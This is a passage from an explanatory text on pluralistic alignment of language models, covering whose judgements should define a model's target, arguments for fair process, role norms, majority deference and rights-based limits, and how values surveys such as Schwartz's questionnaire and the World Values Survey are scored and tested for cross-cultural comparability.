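The human reference is the group of people whose judgements define success for a pluralistic model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) sorts references into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups that share an attribute such as age or religion. A sample of all American adults counts as a whole population if the researchers don't compare Americans with anyone else.

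A model can predict a country's average correctly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example that fits the woman's case. Suppose half of a country is religious, and 80% of religious people would advise her to stay but only 20% of the others would. Overall, 50% would advise staying. A model that reverses the figures for the two groups also predicts 50% overall, even though it is wrong about each group by 60 points.

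Survey estimates are less precise for smaller groups. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If only 40 of them are Catholic women in their thirties, the margin for that group is about 15 points. A developer who trains on the small group's figure may teach the model a difference between groups that exists only in the sample.

A model can also affect people who supply no judgements. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also counts the effects on everyone else. The father will live with the results of the advice even if he never uses a language model. Ziems and colleagues call people like him indirect stakeholders. They say no formula can rank these people, but suggest considering who is missing from design decisions and who is most likely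 to be harmed. A developer who recruits only existing users will probably hear from few 79-year-olds.

### Which combinations researchers have studied

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work that was public by 14 October 2026 and found 70 works on pluralism in language models or closely related subjects. Of these, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. Some cover more than one such combination, so the 29 papers produce 38 entries.

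| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The steerable cell is empty partly because the table includes only work that has a particular population in mind. Researchers who steer a model towards a general perspective, such as utilitarianism, often don't.

The two empty Overton cells are a more serious gap. One of the four papers in the occupied cell, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains a single small model to present several perspectives without help from other models. Like the other three, it uses a whole population as its reference. The woman needs a narrower reference, because the people around her may consider different positions defensible than a general sample would. For example, the idea that a brother should share the care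 may be the first thing people suggest in some places but hardly occur to anyone in others.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that would fill the gap. Researchers would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collect many candidate views, and record which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A view would count for a group only if its members supported it, even if outsiders associate it with them.

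The table may have empty cells for problems that people have worked on, because only one person coded the papers and the criteria excluded 41 of the 70 works. The broad pattern is the same when the table includes only peer-reviewed papers, with 2 Overton entries, 10 steerable and 12 distributional.

### Why a survey result doesn't settle what to do

Even a perfect survey shows only what people believe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that nobody can work out what ought to happen from what people do or think alone, because people can be mistaken. Large majorities have accepted serious injustices in the past, and he warned against tying AI too closely to current morality because people today may well be making similar errors.

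The definitions above still have this problem. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. That works well for uncontroversial matters, but a prejudice that nearly everyone shared would also count as correct.

People's beliefs about value may still deserve weight because they may be evidence of what is right. Gabriel adds that shared moral beliefs help a community cooperate and settle conflicts, so a model that ignored them could do damage even if there were no objective moral facts. These are reasons to take a survey into account, but treating its result as an instruction needs a further argument, and there are several.

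### Fair process

Gabriel starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Thoughtful people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view. Even if a company discovered the true moral theory, building it into AI would impose it on people with reasonable grounds to reject it. Gabriel therefore recommends looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

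He describes several ways to find principles. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. They might also ask which principles they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who could turn out to be either the daughter or the father might reject both a model that always favours the user's career and one that always favours parents. Finally, people could deliberate and vote, with the advantage that they have actually endorsed the result.

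*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) later applied the argument to the popular aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Gabriel and Keeling consider this aim incomplete because it gives too little guidance where several parties are involved. They argue that it also fails to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects.

The proposal leads to an obvious regress. Somebody has to decide who votes, in what forum, and whether votes go to countries or individuals, and deciding that fairly would require another process. Gabriel acknowledges this and replies that designing democratic rules is an art in which no system will be perfect. One imperfect procedure can still be better than another, and deciding without consulting anyone, as a company might, is also a procedure.

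Equal votes may also be unfair when people have unequal stakes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a response to Gabriel, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The father's claim to a say in his own care is surely stronger than a neighbour's claim to see custom upheld, but a vote would count them equally.

A more practical difficulty is that people can agree on principles without settling which answer the model should give. If they unanimously adopted "respect family obligations and personal freedom", the model could still defend either Answer A or Answer B. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine their own application. He cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favor either answer. *AI Alignment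 at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges who interpret vague laws, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. A fair process that settles only the principles therefore leaves many decisions to whoever applies them. To prevent this, the process would also have to cover examples and priorities, which would make it slower and more expensive.

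Two proposals would reduce the effort required. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends less demanding ways to approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept hypothetical agreement, and add that people who disagree can use different systems where a system has little effect on outsiders. Hypothetical agreement saves time, but somebody has to guess what the father would have accepted, and he can't easily correct a wrong guess.

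### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the right standard for an AI system depends on its job. They think RLHF already works this way, even though it is described in terms of preferences. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so they are assessing how well the system does its job rather than saying what they would like for themselves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to other roles, such as a tutor, which should meet the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator, which should be impartial.

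This is a direct reason not to treat the 60–40 split as an instruction. The woman asked for help with a decision, and it isn't obvious why 100 strangers should make it for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard and some options may not be comparable. In their account, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best, and it refuses to help with harming others. Such an assistant would probably give the woman something close to the Overton answer.

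However, this ideal of an assistant isn't neutral between cultures, because it treats the decision as hers. Someone who believes that the family should decide together, or that a good adviser should remind people of their duties, could reasonably say that the model has sided with Answer B before giving any advice. Letting her ask for a more directive answer would help, but it also leaves the choice with her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive account of the role and say that society will have to decide on one collectively. Their position therefore depends on some fair process and shares the problems of that process.

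Respecting users' own values is also difficult because people who have had few opportunities may come to want less, an observation Gabriel cites from the economist Amartya Sen. A woman who says she never wanted a career may mean it, or she may have learned early that daughters in her family don't have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss such cases and acknowledge that legitimate changes in values are hard to distinguish from illegitimate ones. A model that treated every traditional value as a sign of oppression would be insulting and often wrong. The model could instead ask the woman what she would want if, for example, her brother were free to help, and leave the conclusion to her.

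### Deference to local majorities

Perhaps the model should follow the prevailing view in the user's society. Outsiders would then impose their values less, and more people would live with principles they accept. Gabriel finds this idea intuitively appealing, provided the principles have the right kind of support, and notes that societies already judge algorithms by their own standards. For instance, critics in the United States objected that software used to make parole recommendations departed from American ideas of fairness.

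This policy mainly harms minorities. If 60% of a country thinks that an unmarried daughter must stay at home, the other 40% would get an adviser that repeats their neighbours' opinion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly warn that if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgements won't detect it either. They suggest giving more weight to the judgements of those most likely to be harmed, or in some cases giving them a veto.

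The arithmetic shows how much depends on the rule for combining judgements. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules:

w = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's score for an answer, and α sets how much extra weight the rule gives to the lowest scores. At α = 0 the rule gives the plain average. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean replaces it there. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose 60 people give Answer A a 9 and 40 give it a 2, while all 100 give the Overton answer a 6.

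| Rule | Answer A | Overton answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Answer A wins under the plain average and would win a majority vote, but it loses under both of the other rules. The data are identical in each case, and nothing in them shows which α is right. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms of justice need particular attention to their effects on the worst-off, which favours a higher α. (All of these rules also assume that one person's 9 means the same as another's.)

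Local deference also leaves unclear which locality counts. The woman may soon move to another country. If she asks again a month after moving, the model might reverse its advice, although nothing about her father has changed. She may also belong to a religious minority whose members agree with each other more than with other people in their country.

Majorities can support unjust norms. Gabriel argues that popular support in a territory can't make every practice acceptable, unless one accepts a naive form of cultural relativism. Some practices are so oppressive or harmful that developers may need to build in limits against them, even where most people approve.

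### Limits set by rights

Human rights are the leading candidate for such limits. Gabriel thinks they could be the basis of a global overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rights for different reasons. Some may think life is sacred, some may see a contract between citizen and state, and others may support rights because they tend to reduce suffering. Philosophers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

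Rights would restrict how the model could argue, but they wouldn't determine what the woman should do, since both answers are compatible with them. If most people in her country believe that daughters must give up work for their parents but sons need not, a rule against sex discrimination would stop the model from telling her that she has this duty because she is a woman. The model could still report that her neighbours may think so, which she might need to know.

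The guidance a developer can get from human rights depends on which rights it includes. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but rule out few answers. Rights to goods such as health care would rule out more, but Gabriel notes that they have much less support in practice. Human rights also mainly govern what states owe individuals. The father may have a right to care from his government, but that doesn't establish what his daughter owes him.

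Critics object that supposedly universal limits reflect the outlook of the people who wrote them. The history of AI ethics gives this objection some support. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI principles in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on values such as fairness and privacy. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented. The documents also interpreted the same words differently, so the agreement was partly verbal. Google DeepMind (2020), in its summary of Gabriel's paper, concedes that universal human rights are "not wholly uncontested". And even if a philosopher can derive a right from Confucian texts, that doesn't show that people raised in that tradition accept it.

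This objection is a good reason to keep the limits few and to involve more people in writing them, but a weaker reason to prefer local majorities. "Follow the majority wherever you are" is also a universal rule, and many people, including members of minorities everywhere, would reject it. The objection also often depends on treating a culture as having one opinion. A limit that looks foreign to most men in a country may have the support of many women there, and a developer should ask them before dropping it.

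None of these positions seems sufficient alone, but they can be combined. The norms of the role can set the default behaviour, local evidence can show which views the model needs information about, and a small set of rights can exclude some answers. The whole arrangement, including how it applies to difficult cases, would then need approval through a process open to the affected people.

### What a target statement must name

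A usable target statement has to name the behaviour, the people, the scope and the limits. For questions like the woman's, it might read:

> When an adult asks for advice about caring for a parent without naming a viewpoint, the model sets out every position that at least 10% of a representative sample of adults in the user's stated country consider defensible. It does the same for the user's stated religion if the sample includes at least 200 of its members. It recommends one position only if the user asks. It never says that a duty falls on someone because of their sex, though it may report that others believe this.

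By default, the model follows Overton pluralism, presenting the range of reasonable positions within the limit set by the rule about sex, and it gives a recommendation on request. The people whose values count are adults in one country and, where the sample allows, members of one religion. With 200 respondents, a result of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a position near the threshold could fall on either side by chance. The statement covers only advice about caring for a parent, so it gives no guidance on, say, whether the father should have an operation.

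Wu and Bodhwani would add how the researchers collected the judgements and candidate answers and obtained the model's responses, and which measure they used. They also recommend separating descriptions of people's beliefs from decisions about how a system should act on them. A survey can show that 12% of people consider a position defensible, but the 10% threshold and the rule about sex are decisions. The developer should record who made them and why, so that people who object know what to challenge.

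## Measuring values with social-science questionnaires

Defining a target by what people in a country value requires data on those values, which few developers can afford to collect. Social scientists have surveyed values for more than half a century, and language model researchers often borrow their data. Some of the questionnaires cover people's guiding goals, others their opinions on abortion or national pride, and others what they want from a job, so two questionnaires can give quite different pictures of the same population.

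### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the theory behind the questionnaires psychologists use most to measure values. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derived ten values from three universal requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who acted on every impulse would hurt others.

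| Value | Goal | How a questionnaire describes someone who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Makes her own decisions and likes to be free |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Looks for adventures and takes risks |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Seeks every chance to have fun |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Hopes people will recognise what she achieves |
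| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wants to be rich and to have people do as she says |
| Security | Safety and stability | Avoids anything that might put her in danger |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Avoids doing what people would call wrong |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Follows the customs of her family or religion |
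| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Wants to help the people around her |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Thinks everyone should have equal opportunities |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible, and someone can pursue success and status through the same actions. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing success gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz summarises the circle with two dimensions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

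Answer B, which tells the woman to go, mostly expresses self-direction. People might choose Answer A, which tells her to stay, because they care about her father (benevolence), because families there have always done so (tradition), or because the neighbours would disapprove of her leaving (conformity). Schwartz's original survey counts "honoring parents and elders" as a conformity item. So a country's tradition score alone wouldn't show how many people there favour Answer A.

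The evidence for the circle is extensive. Schwartz and his colleagues had data from 64,271 people in 67 countries by the time of the proposal. They used multidimensional scaling, which places two questionnaire items close together on a plot if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. The same broad pattern of neighbours and opposites appeared across the countries.

It is less clear that the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it lacked, and these correlated as expected with the existing values Schwartz's team had assigned them to. But an item can correlate with tradition and still measure something that tradition doesn't cover, and Schwartz accepts that nobody can test completeness definitively. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers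 can divide into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz's refined version has 19, including humility and "face", the wish to avoid humiliation. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese translation consistently measured all 19 among 9,590 people.

### Scoring the portraits

Schwartz's original survey asks people to rate abstract terms such as "social justice", which respondents with little schooling find difficult. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people instead. A respondent reads, for example, about a woman who finds tradition important and tries to follow her family's customs, then answers "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Schwartz deliberately has respondents compare the woman to themselves rather than themselves to the woman, because the reverse might make them think of many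 traits of their own that the portrait doesn't mention.

The European Social Survey, which researchers have run every two years since 2002, used a 21-item version for its first 11 rounds. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the scoring. Three items measure universalism and two measure each of the other values. The researcher reverses the answers so that 6 means "very much like me", averages the items for each value, and then centres the result:

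centred score = score for the value − the person's mean rating of all 21 items

Suppose one respondent scores 4.0 on tradition and averages 4.5 overall, while another scores 3.5 and averages 3.0. Subtracting each person's average gives centred scores of −0.5 and +0.5. The first respondent rated tradition higher, but the second rated it higher relative to her other answers. Schwartz recommends centring because people use rating scales differently, and because what they do depends on how they trade one value against another.

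Centring also discards information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that a high personal mean can show that someone is more guided by values in general. In data from 54,673 people in 29 countries, the personal mean correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life. Self-direction correlated at 0.23 with feeling positive about oneself before centring, but only at 0.09 after it. People who favour the positive end of any scale would produce some of this pattern, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Centring made little difference where one value clearly mattered most, as with tradition and religiosity (0.33 before and 0.30 after). Centred scores are better for a developer who wants to know which values should give way when they conflict, but they can't show whether people care strongly about any of the values.

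The portraits do fairly well on the time check described earlier. Students in Israel answered twice, two weeks apart, and the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the ten values. In Germany, with a gap of six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Random answering couldn't produce these correlations, though they don't show what share of answers stayed the same. Agreement between the items for a single value is lower, averaging 0.57 for the 21-item version on a common measure that normally runs from 0 to 1. Schwartz explains that he chose items to cover different aspects of each value, and suggests combining neighbouring values for more reliable scores.

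Schwartz's choice of items matters to anyone who uses the scores as a target. The tradition score averages an item about following customs with an item about being humble and modest, so a modest person with no interest in custom and a boastful person who keeps every festival both get middling scores. Neither item mentions parents. The questionnaires also leave out context on purpose, and Schwartz notes that people's priorities in a particular situation can differ from their general ones. A woman who rates tradition low might still put her father first, and a later section covers how weakly general scores predict such decisions.

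*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new 20-item version of the questionnaire, which the European Social Survey uses from its 2025–26 round. Each portrait now has a single statement about "this person", and the tradition item adds a brief explanation. Humility is now a separate value, which fixes the problem with the tradition score but leaves tradition with only one item. Researchers can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones, so a developer can't assume that a difference between the 2023 and 2025–26 rounds reflects a change in values.

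Sommer and colleagues also tested the new items in interviews with 21 people in Germany, some of them refugees. Several Ukrainians asked whether they should answer as they would have before the war or as they would now. One participant said traditions didn't matter for the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. The team added the word "now" to the instructions. The woman in the example might also answer differently after a year abroad.

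### The World Values Survey and the Integrated Values Survey

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, mostly asks for opinions, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable or how important God is in the respondent's life. It draws representative samples of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language, so it excludes people living in care homes. Until 2012 it required at least 1,000 people per country. From 2017 it required an effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. An effective sample accounts for the fact that interviewing several people from the same area yields less information than interviewing the same number spread across the country.

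The Integrated Values Survey merges these data with the European Values Study, a sister project. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page lists 466 surveys in the merged dataset, conducted in 118 countries or territories between 1981 and 2022. A smaller joint file for the most recent completed wave has more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, nearly all interviewed between 2017 and 2022. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in early 2024, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork for its next wave started in December 2025. Until the new data are released, developers who train on the joint file may be using opinions up to nine years old.

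A single question can serve directly as a distributional target. *Multilingual != Multicultural* uses the joint data this way, calculating for each topic the weighted share of each country's population on the "in favour" side of the scale's midpoint. These percentages can then be compared with a model's answers. The method is easy to apply and inspect, but it treats mild and strong agreement alike. The latest World Values Survey questionnaire includes a question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, so a developer working on the woman's question could start from the share of her compatriots who agree.

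### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Many researchers use a summary of these surveys instead of the individual questions. One such summary, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map, places each country on the two dimensions introduced earlier, using eight questions and two indexes built from other questions.

| Axis | Questions most closely linked to it, with their codes in the data |
|---|---|
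| Survival to self-expression | Happiness (A008), trust in people (A165), signing petitions (E025), whether homosexuality is justifiable (F118), post-materialist index (Y002) |
| Traditional to secular-rational | Respect for authority (E018), importance of God (F063), whether abortion is justifiable (F120), national pride (G006), autonomy index (Y003) |

The post-materialist index records which aims people would put first for their country, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. The autonomy index records whether they think children should learn independence and determination, or obedience and religious faith.

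Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, set out a version of the calculation that researchers use for language models. They take each country's average answer to the ten items and standardise it, so that every item has the same mean and spread across countries. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten items that varies most between countries (PC1), followed by the weighted sum that captures most of what is left (PC2). Finally they rescale both to match the published map:

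x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Here x runs from survival to self-expression and y from traditional to secular-rational. A country with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = −1 would be at (2.19, −1.62), making it self-expressive but traditional. The weights depend on which countries are analyzed. Nguyen and Ahmad used the 88 countries with complete data, while an earlier study they followed used 107. Researchers also place models on the map by having them answer the same ten items (discussed in a later section).

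The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten items, according to a description of the map hosted by KTH, a Swedish university. This figure covers differences between national averages and does not measure how much people within a country differ. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the same two dimensions barely separated countries.

The makers' interpretation also goes beyond the ten items. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the self-expression axis as showing how far people plan their lives free of "kinship obligations", which is almost exactly what the woman is asking about. But none of the ten items concerns obligations to relatives, so the link is inferred from other attitudes. The same page calls the movement of countries towards the secular and self-expressive corner an "emancipatory moral progression". Developers can use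 the coordinates without accepting that judgement, and probably should set it aside if they want to represent people in the opposite corner fairly.

Schwartz raises a different objection to the post-materialist questions, which ask about goals for the country. People can choose the same goal for different reasons. In Israel, people who stressed security, conformity and tradition were the keenest to give citizens more say in government, supposedly a post-materialist aim. Schwartz suspects they simply opposed the government of the day. He was proposing a rival questionnaire at the time, but he also cites research by Clarke and colleagues in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialist. Questions may also mean different things in different countries, a problem the next section covers.

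### Hofstede's dimensions

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared 53 countries and regions using surveys of IBM employees conducted around 1970. Most of the questions were about work. He scored each country or region on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (valuing competition over care), and uncertainty avoidance. He later added more dimensions.

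These scores describe countries and can't be read as traits of the people who live in them. Suppose that in one country 70% of people put family first and 70% want a strong boss, while in another both figures are 30%. Across the two countries the attitudes are perfectly correlated, and a researcher might combine them into a dimension called "collectivism". Within the first country they could still be unrelated, with 49% of people holding both attitudes, 21% only the first, 21% only the second and 9% neither. Someone there who puts family first is then no more likely to want a strong boss than someone who doesn't (49/70 and 21/30 are both 70%). A country's low individualism score therefore gives a model very little information about any one person from that country.

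Brendan McSweeney, the best-known critic of the scores, argued in 2002 that researchers can't infer a nation's culture from the employees of one company, particularly as some countries had fewer than 200 respondents. Hofstede replied that he was measuring differences between nations, for which matched samples are enough. He argued that IBM's staff did similar work for the same employer everywhere, so nationality was the most obvious remaining explanation for the differences, and that later studies of other groups had supported his results.

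This is a reasonable defence if IBM employees differed from other people in their countries in the same way everywhere. If they all scored ten points higher on individualism, the gaps between countries would be unaffected. But a job at IBM may have attracted an educated elite in Pakistan and fairly ordinary engineers in Germany, and then the measured gaps would be wrong too. Even if Hofstede is right about the gaps, matched samples don't show what share of a country's population holds a given view, which is what a distributional target needs.

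### Making people choose between values

Rating scales let people say that everything is important. The psychologist Milton Rokeach prevented this by having people rank the values in each of two lists of 18 from most to least important. Forced ranking shows priorities directly, but few people can meaningfully decide whether a value belongs in eleventh or twelfth place. Schwartz also considered the lists too long and abstract for general surveys.

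Best–worst scaling makes the task easier. Respondents see a few values at a time and pick only the most and the least important. The researcher arranges the sets so that every value appears equally often. With four values and sets of three, one respondent's answers might be:

| Values shown | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, tradition, self-direction | Benevolence | Tradition |
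| Benevolence, tradition, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Benevolence, self-direction, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Tradition, self-direction, achievement | Self-direction | Achievement |

The simplest score is the number of times a value came out best minus the number of times it came out worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Benevolence scores 3/3 = 1, self-direction 1/3 ≈ 0.33, tradition −1/3 ≈ −0.33 and achievement −3/3 = −1.

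These judgements are comparisons, like the ones in RLHF. Picking the best and worst of five values gives the order of seven of the ten possible pairs, and a researcher could fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the results. Unlike in RLHF, respondents compare the values themselves, so the tone or length of an answer can't sway them. But people may not know what "benevolence" commits them to, and forced choices can still record non-attitudes, so these judgements need the same consistency checks as preference data.

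Best–worst scores always add up to zero when every value appears equally often, so they have the same limitation as centred ratings. A person who cares deeply about all four values can get the same scores as one who barely cares about any. Schwartz says more generally that ranking measures relative importance, while rating measures absolute importance and lets researchers work out priorities afterwards.

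Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters less for groups than for individuals. In 2008 Julie Lee, Geoffrey Soutar and Jordan Louviere tested a best–worst version of Schwartz's survey and again found his circular pattern. Schwartz compared his original survey, in which people pick their most and least important values before rating the rest, with the portraits, which use ratings alone. Among Israeli students, the average importance of the ten values correlated at 0.95 between the two methods. For individual students, scores for the same value correlated at only 0.44 to 0.70. The items were also worded differently, and short scales are noisy, so this isn't a clean test of picking against rating. Still, it suggests that developers can trust either method more for a group's order of priorities than for one user's profile.

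### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Target it suits | Dates and population | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's portraits in the European Social Survey | Broad priorities of a country or large group | Since 2002, people aged 15 and over in Europe and a few nearby countries; new items from 2025–26 | Few items per value and no situations |
| Single questions from the Integrated Values Survey | The share of a country that holds an opinion | 1981–2022, adults in 118 countries or territories, not all in every wave | Covers only the opinions on the questionnaire |
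| Inglehart–Welzel map | Rough comparison of countries | The same surveys, for countries with enough data | Hides disagreement within countries |
| Hofstede's dimensions | Comparison of national work cultures | IBM employees around 1970, 53 countries or regions | Gives neither individual traits nor population shares |
| Best–worst scaling | Priorities within a fixed list of values | Whoever the developer recruits, at the time of the survey | Doesn't show absolute importance |

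None of these would give the share of people who consider each position defensible, which the target statement in the previous section requires. The question about adult children's duty to their parents comes closest, but someone can believe in that duty and still think the woman could reasonably take the job. A developer could use the existing answers to find countries where opinion is divided, then ask new samples of people there about the positions themselves.

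## Testing whether survey scores can be compared across cultures

Suppose 70% of people in one country and 50% in another say that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. Belief in the duty may be more common in the first country, but the translators may have used a milder word for "duty" there, or people there may be more inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. If so, a developer who trained a model on the two figures could teach it a cultural difference that doesn't exist.

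Survey researchers guard against this by testing for measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire item relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Annotators can also read "helpful" differently, but in a survey most people in a country may share the same reading, in which case asking more of them won't reveal the difference.

### How a false difference arises

The tests start from a simple model of how a person answers an item:

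answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person cares about something, such as tradition. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the answers to several items. The loading is how much the predicted answer changes when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer when the value is zero, and the error is the part of a person's answer that the model doesn't predict.

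Suppose a value averages 3.0 in two countries and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 0.5 in the first country and 1.3 in the second, the average answers will be 3.5 and 4.3. A researcher who compares them will report a difference of 0.8 when the value doesn't differ at all. A larger sample doesn't help, because individual errors cancel out while the intercept stays the same. Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the value averaged 3.8 in the first country and 3.0 in the second, the answers in both would average 4.3.

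One cause of unequal intercepts is acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of content. If it raises all 21 of Schwartz's portrait ratings by the same amount, centring removes it, because the person's mean rises by that amount too. Centring corrects little of an error in a single item. Suppose a translation raises the answers to one of the two tradition items by 0.8. The tradition score rises by 0.40 and the mean of all 21 items by only 0.04, so the centred tradition score is still 0.36 too high.

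Extreme responding, a habit of choosing the ends of a scale, stretches the distances between a person's ratings, so centring doesn't remove it either. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, imagines two countries where people are equally favourable to something and should average about 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country prefer the ends of the scale and those in the other prefer the middle, the averages move towards 4 and 3, creating a false gap that approaches a third of the scale's range.

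Translation faults are harder to isolate. *How Harmful Are Survey Translations?* tests Schwartz's values across countries that share a language and countries that don't. The design is sensible, but countries with a common language often share much of their history too.

People also judge themselves against those around them. A woman who visits her father every Sunday may feel neglectful if most daughters around her visit daily, but devoted if most phone once a month. If everyone answers relative to local habits, two countries with very different habits could have the same average score. Better translation can't fix this, because respondents already understand the words.

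### Three levels of invariance

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which value | Only the broad structure of the values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly a value is linked to other things, such as age or opinions |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits the model to all the countries at once, then forces the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal across countries, and checks how much worse it fits at each step. A common guideline rejects the stricter model if a fit index that is close to 1 for a good model falls by more than 0.01 and a second measure also worsens enough. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an introduction to these methods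 with a worked study, notes that a looser limit of 0.02 may suit tests of loadings with more than ten countries, so a borderline result can depend on which limit is used.

Full scalar invariance is rare, so many researchers accept partial invariance, which requires at least two items per value to work the same way in every culture. This helps little with the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire, because most of its values have only two items and both would have to meet that standard.

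### Results for Schwartz's questionnaire

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested that questionnaire on 39,596 people in the 20 countries of the first European Social Survey. Configural and metric invariance held across the 20 countries, but scalar invariance held only within subsets of them. A developer could therefore ask whether people who care more about tradition are also more religious, and whether that link is stronger in Poland than in Portugal. The results don't justify a general ranking of the 20 countries by how much their people care about tradition.

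Even the positive result required merging some values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that several studies could distinguish only seven values and had to combine some neighbours on the circle. Merging tradition with conformity, for example, would blur the distinction between two of the reasons for telling the woman to stay.

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) followed universalism, the only value measured with three items, through six rounds of the survey in 15 countries. This gave 90 groups, one for each country in each round, with 173,071 respondents in total. The exact test allowed averages to be compared across only 37 of these groups, even with one intercept left free. Switzerland and Denmark dropped out of the comparison altogether because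 two of the three items behaved differently there in every round.

They then tried an approximate test, which allows small differences between countries. The researcher assumes that the differences between intercepts have an average of zero and a small variance, rather than requiring the intercepts to be equal, and frees any intercept or loading that departs too far. They found 73 of the 90 groups comparable by this test.

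The approximate result probably overstates how comparable the scores are. Zercher and colleagues used a variance of 0.05, so about 95% of the differences could lie within 0.44 of zero. Later simulations, summarised in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, suggest that accurate rankings may need a variance of 0.005 to 0.01, or differences within about 0.14 to 0.20. The model for the 73 groups also fitted only just well enough, scoring 0.052 on a measure on which a well-fitting model scores around 0.50.

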